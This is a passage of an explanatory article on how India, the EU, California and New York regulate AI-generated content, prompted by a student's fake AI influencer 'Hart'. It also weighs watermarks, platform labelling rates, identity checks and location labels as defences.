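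On 21 April, the day WIRED exposed Hart, India's government proposed that AI labels stay visible for the whole length of a video, as ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026) reports. Vision IAS's *Govt to tighten AI labelling rules for social media over ‘unsatisfactory compliance’* (2026) attributes the proposal to platforms' poor compliance with the existing labelling rules. Viewers of Hart's swimsuit reels were trying to catch one brief picture and could easily have missed a label that appeared only at the start. A continuous label would have helped, but only if Instagram had known to add one.

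The government still presents labels as central to its approach. In August a minister told parliament that platforms must provide clear labels and traceable metadata, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

The April proposal is part of a wider package that would also burden people who have nothing to do with AI. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) warns that the package would let the government treat ordinary users who comment on the news much like registered publishers, leading people to censor themselves. Another part would require platforms to follow the ministry's advisories and guidelines or risk legal action. An official said the ministry might introduce that part separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*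 (2026).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act could apply to an Indian student pretending to be an American. Article 50 requires people who use AI professionally to label deepfakes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a deepfake can show someone who "can plausibly exist". Hart, presented as a nurse from Buffalo, fits that description well enough.

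Personal use is exempt, but a person who regularly makes money from an activity counts as a professional. Sam's Instagram posts brought customers to his Fanvue page, so he would have trouble claiming they were personal. *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, a guide by the law firm William Fry, notes that the exemption is meant to be narrow.

Living in India wouldn't necessarily protect Sam either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the duty to people outside the EU who foresee an audience there, and give posting deepfakes on the "globally accessible internet" as an example. Sam remembers a customer from Germany. He could argue that he was aiming at Americans and that the German found Hart by accident, but her Instagram account was public and anyone in Germany could see it. The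 guidelines aren't binding, so a court might still rule in his favor.

Works that are evidently fictional or satirical need only disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil them. Hart was fictional, but nothing on her Instagram account made that evident.

None of these disclosure duties applied when Sam was posting. They began on 2 August 2026, and content made before then doesn't need a label. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the amendment which postponed other parts of the AI Act left this date in place. The only disclosure duty delayed was the one requiring AI companies to put machine-readable marks in whatever their systems generate. Systems already on the market, such as Nano Banana Pro, had until 2 December.

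Instagram has no labelling duty under Article 50, because the Commission doesn't treat a platform that merely hosts other people's content as a user of the AI. Fanvue might have a different duty, because companies whose AI talks directly to people must design it so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. That duty could now apply if Fanvue's software answered the German customer on its own. It probably wouldn't if Sam read and sent each reply himself, since the customer would be dealing with the AI through a human.

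Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, though regulators can take a small business's size into account. Google would have to take that seriously. A German regulator would have to identify Sam, a student in northern India, and then collect the fine from him, which it seems unlikely to attempt over a few thousand dollars.

### California and New York

California's AI Transparency Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, the month Sam created Hart, but a 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August. WITNESS (2025), an international human rights organisation that works with video and technology, recommended California's "layered" approach to India's government, among other precedents.

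The first layer applies to AI companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the pictures, video and audio they generate, and give the public a free tool for detecting it. From January 2027, large platforms must check uploaded files for this kind of information and show it to viewers. From 2028, the rules will also cover camera makers, so that real photographs can carry proof of their origin too.

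The law doesn't require Sam to do anything. AI companies must offer users a visible label, but users decide whether to include it, and Sam would have declined. The hidden disclosure is more promising because he couldn't simply turn it off, and Google would be unlikely to run a separate generator without it for India. Companies can owe $5,000 a day for each violation.

An older Californian law, in force since 2019, bans using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law defines a bot as an account whose activity is all or almost all automated, and Sam posted to Instagram himself. His automated Fanvue replies come closer to that definition, but the law applies only to very large sites and doesn't punish people who disclose the bot.

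Of the four laws, only New York's names Hart's type of character in its title. It requires anyone who makes an advertisement to disclose a "synthetic performer", meaning an AI-generated figure who appears to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as a particular real one. Hart might have fallen outside this definition if she had looked enough like Jennifer Lawrence for viewers to recognise the actress.

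A post showing Hart in one of Sam's T-shirts, with a link to buy it, would clearly be an advertisement. A reel of her ice fishing might not be, even though the profile led to a Fanvue page. New York's penalty is $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which could have quickly wiped out Sam's earnings. But the state, like a German regulator, would have had trouble finding him and making him pay. The law also exempts sites that carry advertisements, so Instagram would have had no duty to label his posts.

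### How hidden marks work and get lost

The Californian and European laws therefore rely heavily on marks that AI companies put in the file, and the Indian rules also require permanent metadata where technically feasible. The two main ways of marking files fail for different reasons.

Metadata is information stored alongside the picture. Under Content Credentials, a standard that Google and Meta both support, the generator records which tool made the picture, calculates a digital fingerprint of the picture, and signs the record with a secret key. Software can later check that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint still matches the picture. The signature makes the record very hard to forge, but the record is easily lost. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many apps and websites discard it when they compress an upload. Any editing app Sam used to turn his stills into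 reels could also have dropped the record when it exported the video.

Google's watermark, SynthID, slightly changes pixels throughout an image in a pattern that people can't see but Google's detector can read. It is designed to survive cropping, compression and screenshots. Heavy editing can weaken it, and so can running the image through another generator, which redraws it. If Sam used Grok to make an explicit version of a Google-generated image, the watermark may not have survived.

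Hart's ordinary pictures probably still had their watermarks. In November 2025, two months before Sam began, Google made it possible to upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI had made it. Hart's followers could therefore have checked her pictures, but few men would think to check whether a woman they liked was AI-generated. Instagram could not read the watermarks itself unless Google gave it access to a detector.

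Google also put a small visible sparkle on pictures made by users with free or mid-priced accounts. Nobody has reported seeing one on Hart's pictures. Sam may have cropped it out, or used a more expensive plan or another service that didn't add it.

Viewers can conclude little from a missing AI mark, because real photographs usually have none and people can run some generators on their own computers without adding one. If viewers came to expect a label on every AI-generated picture, Hart's unlabelled pictures might look more trustworthy than they do now.

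### How often the labels appear

In 2025, Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube to test whether the platforms would label them. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30 per cent. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. That October, The Washington Post uploaded one AI-generated video carrying Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything, and they had to open the description to see it.

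Even a 30 per cent rate would be useful against Hart, because a follower could see many of her posts. If each post had an independent 30 per cent chance of being labelled, a follower who saw ten would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one label. If Sam posted once a day for four weeks, the chance that none of the posts would be labelled is about one in 22,000.

KQED reports that Hart's account had no AI label. The posts probably all went unlabelled for the same reason, though KQED may not have checked every post, and Sam could have deleted any that Instagram labelled. He used the same generator and probably the same editing steps each time, so if one picture lost its metadata, the rest probably did too. Audits that mix many tools can therefore overstate how well labels work against one persistent person.

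Platforms could catch more AI-generated pictures by guessing from the image itself, but they would also label some real photographs. Nishith Desai Associates expect the uncertainty in India's rules to push platforms towards labelling too much, until users stop noticing the labels. A real nurse whose holiday pictures were wrongly labelled as AI might find it hard to prove she is a real person without sending Instagram her documents.

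### Checking that a creator is a real adult

Sam is a real adult, so checking only that a creator is a real adult would have let him through. Fanvue already checks the identity of its creators, but its customers still thought they were writing to a woman in New York. To stop Hart, a site would have to check that the person in the documents is also the person in the pictures, as OnlyFans does. It would also have to repeat the check, or someone could verify a real woman and then replace her with an artificial one.

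Even an identity check can be evaded. Austin told Fox News that people are already lending their identities to others who want to open accounts, and called it "a whole market". Sam could have offered a woman part of his earnings to pass the check for him. That would have made the scheme slower and less profitable, and given someone else the power to expose him. Those drawbacks might have been enough to deter a student looking for easy money, but a larger operation could treat the payment as a business expense.

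These checks would also put honest users at risk. Many women who sell explicit pictures hide their names from customers, employers and relatives. A site can verify them privately, but it then has to store or process documents linking their legal names to the pictures. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside supplier may have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos. A similar leak from a site like Fanvue could do far more damage. If Instagram demanded documents from everyone, people who anonymously criticise their governments or discuss their sexuality would also risk being identified.

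A voluntary badge for verified people would be less intrusive. It would not have removed Hart, but it could have given a doubtful follower something to look for. But people without a badge would start to look suspicious, including those with good reasons to stay anonymous. Creative Bloq warns that the affair could lead people to trust only influencers who are already famous or known offline. A badge might help newcomers who are willing to be verified, but make the problem worse for the rest.

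### Showing where an account is based

Austin also praised X for displaying the country or region where each account is based, which it began doing in November 2025. Users quickly found popular MAGA accounts run from abroad, including one in Eastern Europe with nearly 400,000 followers. The location label would contradict an important part of Hart's story, though it wouldn't show whether a face is AI-generated.

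Instagram has had a similar feature since 2018 for accounts that reach many people. No report says whether it ever appeared on Hart's profile or, if it did, which country it showed.

Facebook provided one accidental test of disclosure, when the man who saw New Delhi on Hart's profile warned her about India. The location was true of the person behind the profile, but the man assumed that Hart was an American nurse who had gone travelling. When Sung asked Sam whether the man had considered that he might be talking to an Indian, Sam said no.

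This is one man's reaction, as Sam remembers it, and it doesn't show that country labels are useless. Sam had entered the location himself, and plenty of people list places they have visited on their profiles. A notice from Facebook that the account was run from India would have been harder to explain away, especially if it stayed visible while Hart posted about her shifts at a Manhattan hospital. Some followers would still have found an explanation, but others might have asked her about it publicly.

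Sam could have tried to avoid the notice with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country, but X warns viewers when it suspects one. That warning can also appear on the profiles of people who use a VPN for privacy or to get around censorship. Country labels can also mislead, since an American nurse working in Delhi would look foreign and a foreign operator who rented a phone in Ohio might look American. X lets users show a broad region instead of a country, which gives some protection to people in places where speaking freely is dangerous. With that setting, Hart's profile might have shown only South Asia.
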